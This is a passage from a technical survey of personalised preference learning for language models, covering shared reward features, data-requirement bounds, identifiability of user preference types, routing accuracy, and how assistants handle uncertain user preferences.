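Each extra group also leaves less data per group. With 1,000 users and 15 readings each, noise adds less than 0.001 to the error when there are ten equal groups, so it is hardly a reason to avoid a few groups. As the number of groups approaches the number of users, the error from noise rises towards 0.067, the same as when each user is estimated separately.

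Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, analyse the same trade-off for reward models. Their algorithm learns one reward model for each of a fixed number of groups and assigns each user to the group whose model best explains that user's choices. As the number of groups rises, the noise term in their error bound grows and the bias term shrinks. The noise term falls only with the fourth root of the number of comparisons per user, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. For their method of learning individual weights, halving the corresponding term takes four times as much. Much of this gap arises because the proof has to allow for every possible way of assigning users to groups, so the gap isn't good evidence that grouping needs more data in practice.

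### Sharing features between users

The usual way to reduce the data needed per user is to share features between users, as LoRe and PReF do. A shorter way to write their weighted sum of basis functions is

r_i(x, y) = ⟨λ_i, φ(x, y)⟩

where φ holds the shared features and λ_i holds user i's weights. Everyone's comparisons help to train φ, so a new user has to reveal only a few weights.

Sharing features across users can greatly reduce the number of parameters to estimate. Suppose a language model represents each answer with 2,000 numbers, and 1,000 users supply comparisons. Fitting a separate linear reward to each user means estimating 2,000 weights per user, or 2 million in total. If 10 shared features capture everything that users disagree about, the developer needs 20,000 numbers to define the features and 10 weights for each user, or 30,000 in total. That averages 30 per user, of which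 20 define the shared features, and this 20 shrinks as more users join.

Learning the features is the hard part because they are multiplied by the weights, so errors in one can hide errors in the other, and training can settle on a poor solution. Many pairs of features and weights also fit the data equally well. For example, doubling every feature and halving every weight leaves the predictions unchanged. To deal with this, Shenfeld and colleagues arrange the choices in a table, with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses, and use a standard matrix method to extract its main patterns. Training then starts from these patterns, with a penalty that keeps users' weights from becoming too large. Once the features are fixed, finding a new user's weights is ordinary logistic regression, where training can't get stuck at a poor solution.

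Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, independently proposed the same structure and tested whether the features must be learned from data that record who made each choice. Refitting a pooled reward model's last layer to each new user worked no better than leaving the model unchanged. Features learned with rater identities did much better. A developer who has discarded the identities cannot easily compensate by asking new users more questions.

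*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) represents each user as a mixture of a few prototype preferences, with non-negative weights that add up to one. Such a mixture easily represents a user who is 70% one prototype and 30% another, but not someone whose tastes are more extreme than every prototype, however many comparisons they supply. LoRe restricts its weights in the same way, so a LoRe user's reward is always a weighted average of the basis rewards. The weights in PReF and in the reward-feature model of Barreto and colleagues can be negative, so one feature can serve both the people who like it and the people who dislike it.

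| Method | What users share | What is personal | Comparisons from a new user |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | Basis reward functions | Non-negative weights that sum to one | A handful |
| PReF | Basis reward functions | Unrestricted weights | 10–20, chosen to be informative |
| PAL | A map of responses and a few prototypes | Non-negative weights that sum to one | About 20 on Reddit summaries, 40 in simulations |
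| Reward-feature model | Reward features | Unrestricted weights | About 30 (tests used 10–50) |

PReF needs few comparisons partly because it selects which ones to show. After each choice, it calculates which combinations of weights remain most uncertain and generates two responses that differ mainly in that respect. Once it is clear that a user likes short responses, for example, the next pair might differ in formality instead of length. With simulated users, five choices were enough for PReF to outperform a standard reward model. Each choice made in ordinary use would probably reveal less, because many pairs would differ in ways where the user's preference is already clear.

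The other figures also depend on how simple the users' preferences are. In PAL's test on Reddit summaries, one group always preferred longer summaries and the other always preferred shorter ones. A single clear comparison would almost settle which group someone is in, so 20 is not impressively small. Barreto and colleagues simulated more varied raters, who each liked or disliked 13 features of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs. There are 8,192 possible raters, and ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 1,024 of them. With ten comparisons, their model predicted about 70% of new users' choices.

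Some of these methods predict new users' preferences less accurately than those of users in the training data. In a later comparison on simulated users with very different tastes, *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that PReF's accuracy fell from 94.4% for training users to 81.1% for new ones, below a pooled model's 90.5%. One possible cause is the penalty on large weights, which pulls a new user's weights towards zero, meaning no preferences. Pulling them towards the population average would be closer to partial pooling, and would give the user roughly the pooled model until there was evidence for something else. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that PAL start a user with no history at the average of all previously seen users.

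### More people or more comparisons from each

A developer with a fixed budget has to decide how to spread it between raters. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on the gap between a model's error on the training data and its error on the whole population, including people who never rated anything. With m raters who each supply n comparisons, the main term is proportional to

√[(V_within / n + V_between) / m]

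V_within is how much the model's error varies from one comparison to another for the same person, and V_between is how much its average error varies from person to person. Collecting more comparisons from each rater reduces only the error from V_within, whereas adding raters reduces the error from both. With 100 raters, some error would remain even after a million comparisons from each, because 100 people may not represent everybody else.

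If the budget is fixed, the bound is therefore smallest with one comparison per rater. If the two variances are equal and the budget covers 10,000 comparisons, asking 100 people for 100 comparisons each makes the main term about seven times as large as asking 10,000 people for one each. In practice, one comparison per rater is too few to train personal models, because it gives almost no information about a person's weights, and a model has to see several choices by the same person to learn which tastes go together. But the bound does suggest that once each rater has supplied enough comparisons to estimate their weights roughly, the developer should spend the next part of the budget on new people.

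The bound also supports pooling when people agree. A model that can tell users apart can represent more patterns, so it needs more data to rule out the wrong ones. If everyone has the same preferences, the developer needs this extra data but gains nothing from personalising. The amount of extra data grows only with the logarithm of the number of patterns, though, so a modest amount of real disagreement could be enough to justify personalising.

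For PAL, Chen and colleagues separate what the training users must supply from what a new user must. Suppose the language model describes each response with D numbers and PAL uses K prototypes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the extra error for a new user is at most

√[(D² + D · K²) / m] + √(K / n)

where m is the number of training users and n is now the number of comparisons from the new user. The second term is small once n is well above K, and K might be only two or five. Without prototypes, the number of comparisons needed would grow with D instead, which is often in the hundreds or thousands. However, the new user can do nothing about the first term, which comes from errors in the part of the model that everyone shares. If D is 768, a common size, D² is about 590,000, so the guarantee becomes useful only with a very large number of training users. PAL worked in experiments with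 far fewer, and the bound is probably very cautious. It also covers only a simplified version of PAL, with a linear map and responses drawn at random.

Park and colleagues go one step further and bound how much reward a user loses because the policy was trained on an imperfect reward model. With k shared features, m users and n comparisons from each, the loss is at most a constant times

C · √[k · S / (m · n) + (k + log m) / n]

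S measures how complicated the possible reward models are. For linear features, it is about dk + mk, ignoring a logarithmic factor, compared with md when each user has separate weights for all d inputs. The dk term comes from learning the features, which users share, and the mk term comes from learning each user's weights. C depends on how well the comparisons cover the responses a good policy would give. If the data contain few such responses, C is large and even a big dataset may not help much.

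Park and colleagues also prove that, for any method, there are cases in which a user's loss is at least on the order of √(k/n), where k is the number of features the user's tastes involve and n is the number of comparisons the user provides. Someone whose tastes involve 20 features therefore needs about twice as many comparisons as someone whose tastes involve 10 to reach the same loss, and halving anyone's loss takes four times as many. For linear features, the method's guarantee is worse than this lower limit by a factor of about √k. Very decisive users need many more comparisons here too, because the omitted constants grow exponentially with the range of rewards.

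### Whether users differ in the right ways

More data may not help if it comes from people who are too similar. Suppose that only technical detail and plain language matter, and that everyone in the training data weights them equally. Their choices depend only on the sum of the two scores, so a model that scores an answer 3 for detail and 1 for plainness makes the same predictions as one that scores it 1 and 3. No number of further comparisons from these people would show which is right. Either model works equally well for them, but a new user who cares only about detail could get the wrong answers, even after telling the system exactly what they want.

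Park and colleagues rule this out by assuming that users' weights are spread evenly over all k features. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) uses a weaker assumption, under which users' weight vectors need to cover only the directions in which an error could change the best response. A feature that only changes the order of the bad responses can remain poorly estimated.

To make this precise, Kang compares the true model with an alternative that has almost the same user weights but different features. If g(x, y) is the difference between the two sets of features, user i can notice it only through ⟨λ_i, g(x, y)⟩. The amount of evidence against the alternative therefore depends on

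average, over users, prompts and responses, of ⟨λ_i, g(x, y)⟩²

Kang's user-diversity condition requires this average to stay above some positive level for every such alternative that would lead to noticeably worse responses. The condition certainly holds if the users' weight vectors span every dimension of φ. In the example with detail and plain language, every user's weights point the same way, so they span only one of the two dimensions.

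When the condition holds, Kang proves that a simple greedy learner has bounded regret. The learner shows users responses that its current model ranks highly, records their choices, and refits the model. Regret is the reward lost by recommending the response the model ranks first instead of the one that is best for the user. Bounded regret means that the total loss never exceeds a fixed amount, however long the system runs, so serious mistakes eventually stop. When the condition fails, Kang proves that the worst-case total regret of any learner in a broad class grows at least as fast as log T, where T is the number of rounds. At a log T rate, mistakes would become rarer, but the total loss would keep growing without limit.

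The second result is that, when learning from a fixed dataset, the learner needs a number of comparisons proportional to log(1/ε) to bring the expected regret below ε. Each tenfold reduction in regret therefore requires the same number of additional comparisons, whereas it would require ten times as much data if the number needed were proportional to 1/ε.

These results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is a reward gap, meaning that for every user and almost every prompt, the best response beats the runner-up by at least a fixed amount. Once the model's errors are smaller than half this gap, it always ranks the best response first and regret drops to exactly zero. Real users are often nearly indifferent between two good answers, in which case each mistake does little harm, but small mistakes could continue indefinitely. The second assumption is compactness, a technical condition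 that keeps the set of possible models bounded and closed. The theorems also assume a finite number of users, so they cover people already in the system but not a newcomer with different tastes.

The reward gap and compactness assumptions may make the diversity condition redundant. Kang's theorem for fixed datasets needs only those two. If no user could notice a difference between two models, both would give each user the same rewards and so recommend the same responses. Compactness and the reward gap extend this argument to very small differences. An alternative that recommends much worse responses must therefore be detectable from users' choices, which is what the diversity condition requires. If this reasoning is right, the condition always holds in the setting of Kang's theorems, and the case that the lower bound describes cannot arise.

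The degree of diversity still matters a great deal. Suppose 99% of users care only about detail and 1% care only about plain language. Together they span both features, so the condition holds. But an error in the plain-language feature affects only one user in a hundred, so it produces about a hundredth as much evidence as an equal error in the detail feature. A developer could have millions of comparisons in total and still know too little about the minority's preferences to personalise for them.

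Bounded regret can still be large. Kang's formula for fixed datasets includes a loss gap, which is how much worse the closest wrong model fits users' choices than the correct one. If users choose between two responses, rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the loss gap is 0.1, each tenfold reduction in the error bound takes about 214,000 more comparisons across all users. This is a worst-case guarantee, so the true requirement could be much lower. In Kang's simulation, 10 users with clear preferences chose between responses over 400,000 rounds. Total regret levelled off early, but in the quickest of the three runs the last mistake came in round 102,781, after roughly 10,000 comparisons per user. Kang simulated only a diverse population, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when users are too similar.

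### When more comparisons are not enough

The way a system uses comparisons can also limit what it learns from them. An assistant that personalises from examples in its prompt has to infer the user's weights as it reads, without a separate fitting step. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) studied this in a very simple version of the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. Their model had a single layer with linear attention, so it could only average the user's past choices and apply a fixed linear correction. They proved that it predicts some users' choices wrongly even with unlimited examples.

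How often a user chooses the favoured response doesn't rise in proportion to the strength of their preference. Suppose each comparison differs in only one feature, always by the same amount. A user with a weight of 1 chooses the favoured response 73% of the time, and one with a weight of 4 does so 98% of the time. The share of choices for the favoured response minus the share against it is about 0.46 for the first user and 0.96 for the second. A linear correction that recovers the first user's weight exactly would estimate the second user's at 2.1 instead of 4, and predict a rate of 89% instead of 98%. With several features, such distortions can also change which response the model predicts the user will prefer.

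Sun and colleagues describe this as a basic limit of learning from binary choices, but their proof covers only this architecture. Logistic regression, given the same features and enough varied comparisons, would recover both weights. Language models have many layers and can make non-linear corrections, so the theorem doesn't show that they would fail in the same way. However, when Barreto and colleagues put ten of a simulated user's choices in the prompt, two older models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o (both from 2024), predicted further choices no better than chance. The simulated users had odd tastes, such as liking or disliking adverbs, that a language model would be unlikely to guess from ten examples.

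Richer feedback can reduce the number of comparisons needed. People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, so response times help show how strong a preference is, while the choice alone shows only which option the person preferred. Sun and colleagues show that adding response times lets even their simple transformer recover the weights of users it has never seen, and improves predictions on data from real decisions. Response times from ordinary chatbot use would be harder to interpret, since a long pause may only mean that the answer was long or that the user was doing something else.

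## Assigning users to preference types

Learning what each type of user wants is of little use if the assistant mistakes one type for another. Someone who likes short summaries but receives the long version meant for other users would have been better off with a medium one. Routing, the step that assigns users to types, has to be accurate enough for personalised responses to beat the best single response given to everyone. The accuracy needed depends on how good that common response is and how much harm a mistake does.

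### The break-even accuracy

Let r be the value to a user of the response suited to their own type, w the value of a response suited to another type, and c the value of the best common response. If the router finds the right type with probability p, users receive on average

p · r + (1 − p) · w

This is more than c whenever p exceeds

p* = (c − w) / (r − w)

In the earlier example, one type of user wants long summaries and the other wants short ones, but both value a medium summary at 3. Each type values its favourite at 4 and the other type's at 0, so the break-even accuracy is 3/4, or 75%. A router that is right 70% of the time would give users an average of 2.8, less than the 3 they would get from the medium summary. If the wrong summary did harm, worth −4, the break-even accuracy would rise to 7/8, or 87.5%.

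The router therefore has to be more accurate to be worth using when the compromise is better or mistakes do more harm. When the wrong summary is worth 0, a correct assignment gains 1 point over the medium summary and a mistake loses 3, so it takes three correct assignments to offset each mistake. When the wrong summary is worth −4, a mistake loses 7 points, so it takes seven.

The required accuracy, p*, is also never lower than the accuracy of always guessing the most common type. A developer could serve everyone that type's favourite, so c must be at least as high as the average result of doing so. If a share q of users belong to the most common type, and r and w are the same for everyone, then c ≥ q · r + (1 − q) · w, so p* ≥ q. For example, a router that is right 85% of the time does harm if 90% of users are of one type.

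Overall accuracy can hide large differences between types, which is one reason to test that each group gains. Suppose the wrong response is worth −4, 70% of users belong to one type, and the router correctly identifies 98% of them but only 65% of the rest. Overall accuracy is then 88.1%, just above the bar. Users in the majority average 3.84, but those in the minority average 1.2, less than the 3 they would have got from the common response.

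The developer can also route only some users. Suppose a router predicts users' types with 90% confidence for half of them and 50% for the other half, and is right that often. Its overall accuracy is 70%, below the 75% threshold. But if the developer serves the tailored response only to the first half and the medium summary to everyone else, the average value is 3.3. With more than two types, the developer can apply the same approach by averaging each candidate response's value over the types, weighted by each type's probability for this user, and serving the response with the highest average. Both methods work only if the router's stated probabilities match how often it is right.

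### Where the evidence comes from

A user's stated preferences are the most direct evidence, but many users state very few. In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) point out that users can rationally leave out details, because explaining a weak preference may take more time than it saves. Stated preferences also go out of date. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) describe a user who tells the assistant she likes savoury food, later talks about trying nearby bakeries, and eventually acquires a taste for sweet things. An assistant that keeps recommending savoury snacks based on her original statement is assigning her to the wrong preference type, even though it remembers that statement correctly.

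Past choices can reveal preferences that people wouldn't think to describe, but a new user has no past choices. Choices are also recorded by account, and several people may share one. If one member of a household always picks detailed answers and another always picks plain ones, their combined history looks like that of one person with no preference. Or the system may assign the account to the preference type of whoever uses it more, which is wrong for the other person every time. Collecting more choices from the account won't fix either problem.

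One person can also have several roles. A doctor may want clinical detail when preparing a case and plain language when drafting a leaflet for patients. The doctor's preference type then depends on the task as much as on the person, and the current prompt is better evidence of it than average past behaviour. The prompt is always available and up to date, but a short factual question is little evidence of how someone wants the answer written.

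*APM* (Spohn, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) measured how well a router can infer style preferences from the way people write. Each simulated user had a trait, such as writing enthusiastically, and a hidden random rule linked that trait to a preferred style of answer, such as a persuasive one. Because the rule was random, the router could not rely on stereotypes about enthusiastic people and had to learn the link from other users. A small classifier predicted the preferred style from a user's earlier prompts, and the language model then received an instruction to write in that style.

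With Qwen-3.5-27B as the language model and two earlier prompts per user, the routed answer was better than the default for 1.79 times as many users as it was worse for. Perfect routing raised this ratio to 2.88, so routing errors removed a good part of the possible benefit. The ratio rose from 1.52 with one earlier prompt to 2.21 with four. It was only 1.23 when the router was trained on 500 users instead of 4,000.

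The random rule also makes the test easier in one respect. Under this rule, users on average neither like nor dislike the default answer, so the router has no good compromise to beat. Real users share many tastes, so a real router would have to beat a better compromise.

### How well demographics predict preferences

A company may know a user's age, gender and nationality before the user has typed anything, which makes them attractive evidence. But a clear difference between groups can be a poor guide to individuals. If 60% of older users and 40% of younger users prefer formal answers, assigning people by age would be right only 60% of the time, below the 75% needed in the summary example.

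Most of the research concerns annotators who judge texts, for example by rating how toxic a comment is. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski and colleagues gave a model separate layers for different groups of annotators, grouped by one demographic attribute at a time. The model predicted individual ratings no better than a model without demographic information or one with randomly shuffled groups. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average.

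*When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) reported a more favourable result on the same kind of task. Predictions of individual ratings improved by 10% with demographic information, by 10% with annotators' survey answers, and by 22% with both. One likely reason for the difference is that this model used several attributes together. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) also found that rich combinations of attributes explain a substantial part of the variation, even though single attributes may not.

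Results based on combinations of many attributes can be misleading, however. Five attributes with four categories each give 1,024 combinations, so in a dataset with a few hundred annotators, many combinations would describe just one person. A model could then learn that person's habits and appear to have learned something about the group. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) compared demographic attributes with a plain annotator identifier and found that much of the attributes' apparent benefit came from models learning how particular people annotate. The models had learned little about how people with those attributes annotate in general.

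Adding individual data to demographics can make predictions much more accurate, though not in every model. *When the Majority is Wrong* reports that an earlier system, Jury Learning, had an average error of 0.81 points when it used demographics and 0.61 when it was also given annotator identifiers. Identifiers did not help the paper's own model, whose error was 0.77 with demographics alone and 0.80 with identifiers added.

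None of these studies tested preferences between chatbot answers, where demographics might matter more or less. At best, demographics seem useful as a starting point for new users, since a single clear choice can outweigh them. Suppose a user's age makes them 60% likely to prefer formal answers, and users of each type pick their favoured style 88% of the time. If the user's first choice is an informal answer, the probability that they prefer formal answers falls to 17%.

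### Whether the data reveal the types at all

The discussion so far assumes that the developer already knows the types. Usually the developer has to discover them from comparisons. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) show in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that the most common kind of data may not contain enough information to do this. They assume that a user's reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights that differ between users. If each user makes one choice between two responses, even data from infinitely many users doesn't determine how the weights vary, but it does if each user picks a favourite from three responses.

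The third option helps because comparisons between two options can hide opposing preferences. Suppose half of users value long, medium and short summaries at 4, 2 and 0, and the other half value them at 0, 2 and 4. In any comparison between two lengths, the halves cancel out and each length wins 50% of the time, just as it would if nobody cared about length. But if users choose from all three, only 12% pick the medium summary, because neither half values it most. If users didn't care about length, 33% would pick it.

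Collecting several choices from the same person also helps. If each user compares a long summary with a medium one and then a medium one with a short one, about 79% of the divided population choose the longer summary both times or the shorter one both times, compared with 50% of users who don't care about length. The standard comparison of two responses can therefore still reveal types if the developer records who made each choice.

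Anonymous comparisons can sometimes be enough to recover users' preference types. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) considers two types of user who compare the same n responses. The unknowns are n − 1 relative scores for each type and the share of users who belong to the first, or 2n − 1 in total. Each pair of responses has one win rate, which gives n(n − 1)/2 win rates. With three responses there are 3 win rates for 5 unknowns, and with four there are 6 for 7, so the types cannot be recovered. With five there are 10 for 9, so recovery may be possible.

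Even then, the data may not determine the types for some populations. As *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) explains, strict identifiability means that the data determine the types for every possible population, whereas generic identifiability allows a negligible set of exceptions. Two equally common types with exactly opposite tastes are one such exception, because every response wins half its comparisons, however many there are. Real populations are unlikely to be perfectly balanced, but identifying the types in a nearly balanced one would take a great deal of data. Chatbot datasets also tend to have only two responses per prompt, so the developer has to assume that tastes carry over from one prompt to another.

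Forcing people to choose also makes their disagreement ambiguous. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether disagreement in forced-choice data reflects lasting differences between people, ties that the format hides, or both. A "no preference" button would be a simple way to separate some of the ties from real disagreement.

### Finding the types and assigning users together

If the developer knew the types, it would be easy to work out who belongs to which, and if it knew who belonged together, it could fit a model to each type. Expectation-maximisation deals with this circularity by alternating between the two steps. Chidambaram and colleagues apply it to DPO in a method called EM-DPO. It starts with K copies of the language model and treats all types as equally common. The assignment step then calculates how probable it is that user i belongs to type k:

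γ_ik = η_k · P_k(user i's choices) / Σ_l [η_l · P_l(user i's choices)]

Here η_k is the estimated share of users in type k, and P_k is the probability that type k's model assigns to all of the user's choices together. Suppose two types are equally common, and the first type's model assigns each of a user's choices a probability of 0.7 while the second's assigns 0.4. The probability that the user belongs to the first type is 84% after three choices and 99.6% after ten.

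In the fitting step, EM-DPO retrains each type's model with DPO, weighting every user's comparisons by γ_ik, and updates the shares. It then repeats both steps. If the copies were identical, they would all fit each user equally well and the types would never separate, so some randomness is needed to make them differ. The developer has to choose K. The derivation assumes that every type is equally likely to receive each prompt.

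MaxMin-RLHF and the grouping algorithm from the previous section assign each user only to the best-fitting type. EM-DPO instead lets a user whose type is unclear contribute to several types, in proportion to the probability that the user belongs to each. This is safer early on, when the types are still rough and a firm assignment could reinforce a mistake.

*Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) gives a guarantee for a simpler method, which scores each item by how often a user preferred it minus how often they rejected it, then groups users with similar scores. With t types, n users and no more items than users, the method needs on the order of t · n comparisons per type, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the types are equally large, that is about t² comparisons per user, so doubling the number of types roughly quadruples the comparisons each user must supply. The users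 all judge the same list of items, which is easier than generalising to new prompts.

There is little evidence from real people. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, clustered 21 annotators of Reddit summaries into two groups and trained a reward model for each. The group models correctly predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices, compared with 52.1% for the pooled model. All three are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so we can't conclude much from the study about whether better models would find useful groups.

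### Routing by prompt

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, built a router for preferences that change with the task. They start from a frozen reward model with 3 billion parameters and train several small reward heads on top of it. A router reads the prompt x and gives each head k a weight f_k(x):

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = Σ_k f_k(x) · σ(r_k(x, y₁) − r_k(x, y₂))

This stage needs only ordinary comparisons and a penalty on the router for giving one head all the weight. It separates different kinds of preference, but the prompt alone is often not enough to tell which kind a user has.

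In the next stage, the router therefore learns from comparisons that come with a description of what the user wants, such as scientific rigour or humour. After each comparison, it updates the weights by the rule

new weight of head k ∝ old weight · exp(−L_k / τ)

L_k is the head's loss, which is small if the head gave the user's choice a high probability. τ controls how quickly the weights move. The router then learns to produce the updated weights from the prompt and description. With τ = 1, the weight update is the same as EM-DPO's assignment step for a single comparison. Fifty described examples per criterion were enough to get most of the improvement.

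The main tests used RPR, a dataset with nine criteria for a good answer, and HelpSteer2, which has five. Preference-700K is a much larger collection of ordinary comparisons.

| Trained on | Tested on | Pooled reward model | Mixture with fixed weights | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPR | RPR | 65.9% | 78.4% | 82.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2 | 76.3% | 76.0% | 78.3% |
| HelpSteer2 | RPR | 77.5% | 78.4% | 81.3% |
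| Preference-700K | RPR | 80.0% | 79.0% | 81.1% |

Much of the 16-point gain in the top row is due to a weak pooled model. Shen and colleagues removed training pairs on which all the criteria agreed, so the pooled model learned from mostly contradictory evidence. A pooled model trained on Preference-700K scored 80.0% on the same test, only about two points below the best MiCRo result.

The gains were also uneven. Within RPR, MiCRo raised accuracy from 42% to 86% on preferences for factual accuracy but lowered it from 84% to 75% on preferences for storytelling. The router could read what the user wanted, so these tests show that it can follow a stated preference. As Shen and colleagues acknowledge, real users often leave their intentions implicit, and working them out is harder.

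### Asking, hedging and falling back

When the type is uncertain, the assistant can ask. Suppose again that the right response is worth 4, the wrong one 0 and the common one 3, and that asking reveals the user's type but the effort of answering reduces the value by 0.5. Asking then yields 3.5, which is better than giving the common response, and better than guessing unless the router is more than 87.5% sure. If the effort reduces the value by more than 1, the common response is better than asking. Asking about a lasting preference can be worth more than this calculation shows, because the answer may also improve later conversations.

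Park, Donahue and Raghavan model an assistant that asks about some of a user's n yes-or-no preferences about a response and guesses the rest. Each question counts as much against the assistant as one wrong guess. Users come from two groups with opposite tastes, and each of a user's preferences differs from the group's with some probability. If the groups are equally large and users rarely differ from their group, one question is usually worthwhile. If users' preferences are nearly random, the answer to one question reveals little about the other preferences, so the assistant should guess them all.

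Maximising the average can leave a small group badly served. If 10% of users belong to the minority and everyone shares their group's preferences, guessing the majority's preferences causes 0.1 · n mistakes per user on average, so asking a question is worthwhile only when n is above 10. With n = 8, the assistant does best on average by never asking, and every minority user gets a response that is wrong in all eight respects.

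Giving more weight to the worst-off users can therefore justify asking more questions. Park, Donahue and Raghavan tested this on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, treating each question as 0.3 times as bad as a wrong guess. Four questions gave the highest average welfare. The best number rose to nine with a strong aversion to inequality, and to all ten with a still stronger one. In their theoretical model, however, a very strong aversion to inequality can reduce the best number to zero.

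The assistant can also hedge, by offering both versions or mixing features that suit different types. In the same model, hedging is never best for average welfare but can be best for someone who cares about inequality, because it makes a completely wrong response less likely. This result assumes that preferences add up one by one, but a mixture of two good answers can easily be worse than either.

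Chidambaram and colleagues propose a single fallback policy for users whose type is unknown. It minimises the largest regret, which is the most that any type loses compared with its own ideal policy. If we ignore the penalty for moving away from the reference model, this policy would serve the medium summary when types A and B value it at 3, since neither then loses more than 1. When they value it at only 1, the policy would alternate between long and short summaries. Unlike the max-min rule discussed earlier, it doesn't change if one type's rewards all rise by a constant. But protecting the worst-off type may lower the average reward, so this policy may differ from the best common response in the break-even formula.

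### Measuring how uncertain an estimate is

All these decisions need a realistic measure of uncertainty. LoRe and PReF estimate one set of weights per user and treat it as equally reliable whether it rests on three comparisons or thirty. Variational reward factorisation (VRF), introduced in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, uses a probability distribution instead. An encoder turns each of a user's past comparisons into an estimate m_i with variance s_i², and VRF combines them:

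user's estimate = Σ(m_i / s_i²) / Σ(1 / s_i²)

user's variance = 1 / Σ(1 / s_i²)

Clearer comparisons count for more. VRF represents each basis reward function by a distribution too, and gives the user more weight on the functions whose distributions are closest to theirs. For a new pair of responses, it calculates the weighted average M of the basis functions' reward gaps, and the variance V between them. The predicted probability is

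σ(M / √(1 + 0.39 · V))

Suppose a user puts equal weight on two basis functions. One favours the first response by 4 points, and the other favours the second by 2. The mean difference, M, is 1, which would normally give a 73% chance of choosing the first response. But the variance, V, is 9, so VRF predicts 62%.

On simulated users with very different tastes, VRF predicted 95.3% of choices, compared with 90.4% for a pooled model. The gains were smaller on real people's choices, from 60.1% to 61.8% on PRISM, where users had only 5.7 conversations on average, and from 60.9% to 62.9% on Reddit summaries. VRF's predicted probabilities were also closer to actual frequencies in most tests. The average gap fell from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points on PRISM, but rose slightly, from 11.6 to 12.2, on the larger of two Reddit datasets.

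Better probabilities don't make the assistant cautious by themselves. Dividing M by a positive number never changes which response scores higher, so a developer still needs a rule for when to ask or fall back. Every extra comparison also reduces the user's variance, even if it contradicts the others, unless the encoder marks it as unclear. In one case study, a user with ten comparisons across five styles had a lower uncertainty score (0.56) than a user with three consistent ones (0.75). Two people sharing an account could therefore look like one well-understood person with middling tastes.

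### Whether assistants adapt to uncertainty

Dey and colleagues tested whether language models change their behaviour when a remembered preference becomes doubtful. They first showed annotators 500 dialogues in five languages and asked which of several kinds of reply they preferred. Annotators chose the reply that acted on the user's stated preference 90.4% of the time when nothing contradicted it, but only 8.5% of the time when the evidence had become ambiguous. In the ambiguous cases, most preferred a reply that asked for information (27.0%), checked whether the preference still held (28.4%) or offered options without committing to one (26.6%).

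The researchers then built a benchmark of 2,939 simulated conversations with 250 personas, in which preferences stay the same, become uncertain or change. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7, and scored each reply by whether its main strategy was one people found acceptable in that situation.

| State of the preference | People who preferred a reply acting on it | Model replies that mainly acted on it | Model replies with an acceptable strategy |
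|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 90.4% | 83% | 83.1% |
| Uncertain | 8.5% | 59% | 36.9% |
| Revised | 6.2% | 52% | 47.9% |

When the preference was uncertain, the models picked an acceptable reply 82.4% of the time from four candidates, two of which were acceptable. They also carried out the right strategy on 95% of turns when the prompt told them which to use. They had more difficulty choosing a strategy unprompted. The best model, GPT-5.4, used an acceptable one in 62% of uncertain cases. Closed models did much better than open ones, so the problem may shrink as models improve.

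Changing the prompt helped little. Supplying an accurate history of the user's preferences had almost no effect. Adding worked examples improved replies to revised preferences by 4.7 points but worsened replies to established ones by 3.4. Training worked better. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of acceptable strategies in four open models from 48.0% to 55.5%. Adding a reward for internal activations that matched the strategies people prefer in each situation raised it to 65.5%.

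Language models wrote the conversations and did most of the scoring, although human annotators largely agreed with the labels. The study shows that people dislike confident use of weak evidence. But the annotators weren't offered a pooled response, one that ignored the doubtful preference and gave a good answer for everyone, so the study can't show whether people would rather receive that or answer a question from the assistant.

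## Whether different types of user have been observed on the same prompts

Knowing a user's type helps only if the developer also knows how that type wants the prompt answered. But users write their own prompts, and different types tend to ask about different things. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and are more inclined than lay users to like them. If lay users rarely ask about those topics, the developer can't tell from the data whether the topics call for detailed answers or experts simply like detail.

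### Whether a preference belongs to the user or the prompt

Suppose, with invented figures, that experts ask only about drug interactions and choose the more detailed answer 90% of the time. Lay users ask only about headaches and choose it 10% of the time. At least three explanations fit these choices equally well, but they make different predictions about what would happen if the users swapped topics:

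| What determines the preference for detail | Expert, drug interactions | Lay user, headaches | Lay user, drug interactions | Expert, headaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the user | 90% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Only the prompt | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Both equally | 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% |

More data of the same kind would never settle the matter, because the three explanations agree about every prompt that each type actually sends.

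While each type of user keeps to its usual topics, a pooled model could serve them all as well as a personalised model, because the user's type can be inferred from the prompt. It could learn, for example, to give detailed answers about drug interactions and plain ones about headaches. Knowing the user can improve an answer only when more than one type sends similar prompts, such as when a lay user starts a new medicine and asks what it interacts with. Those may also be the prompts on which the developer has the least evidence about one of the types.

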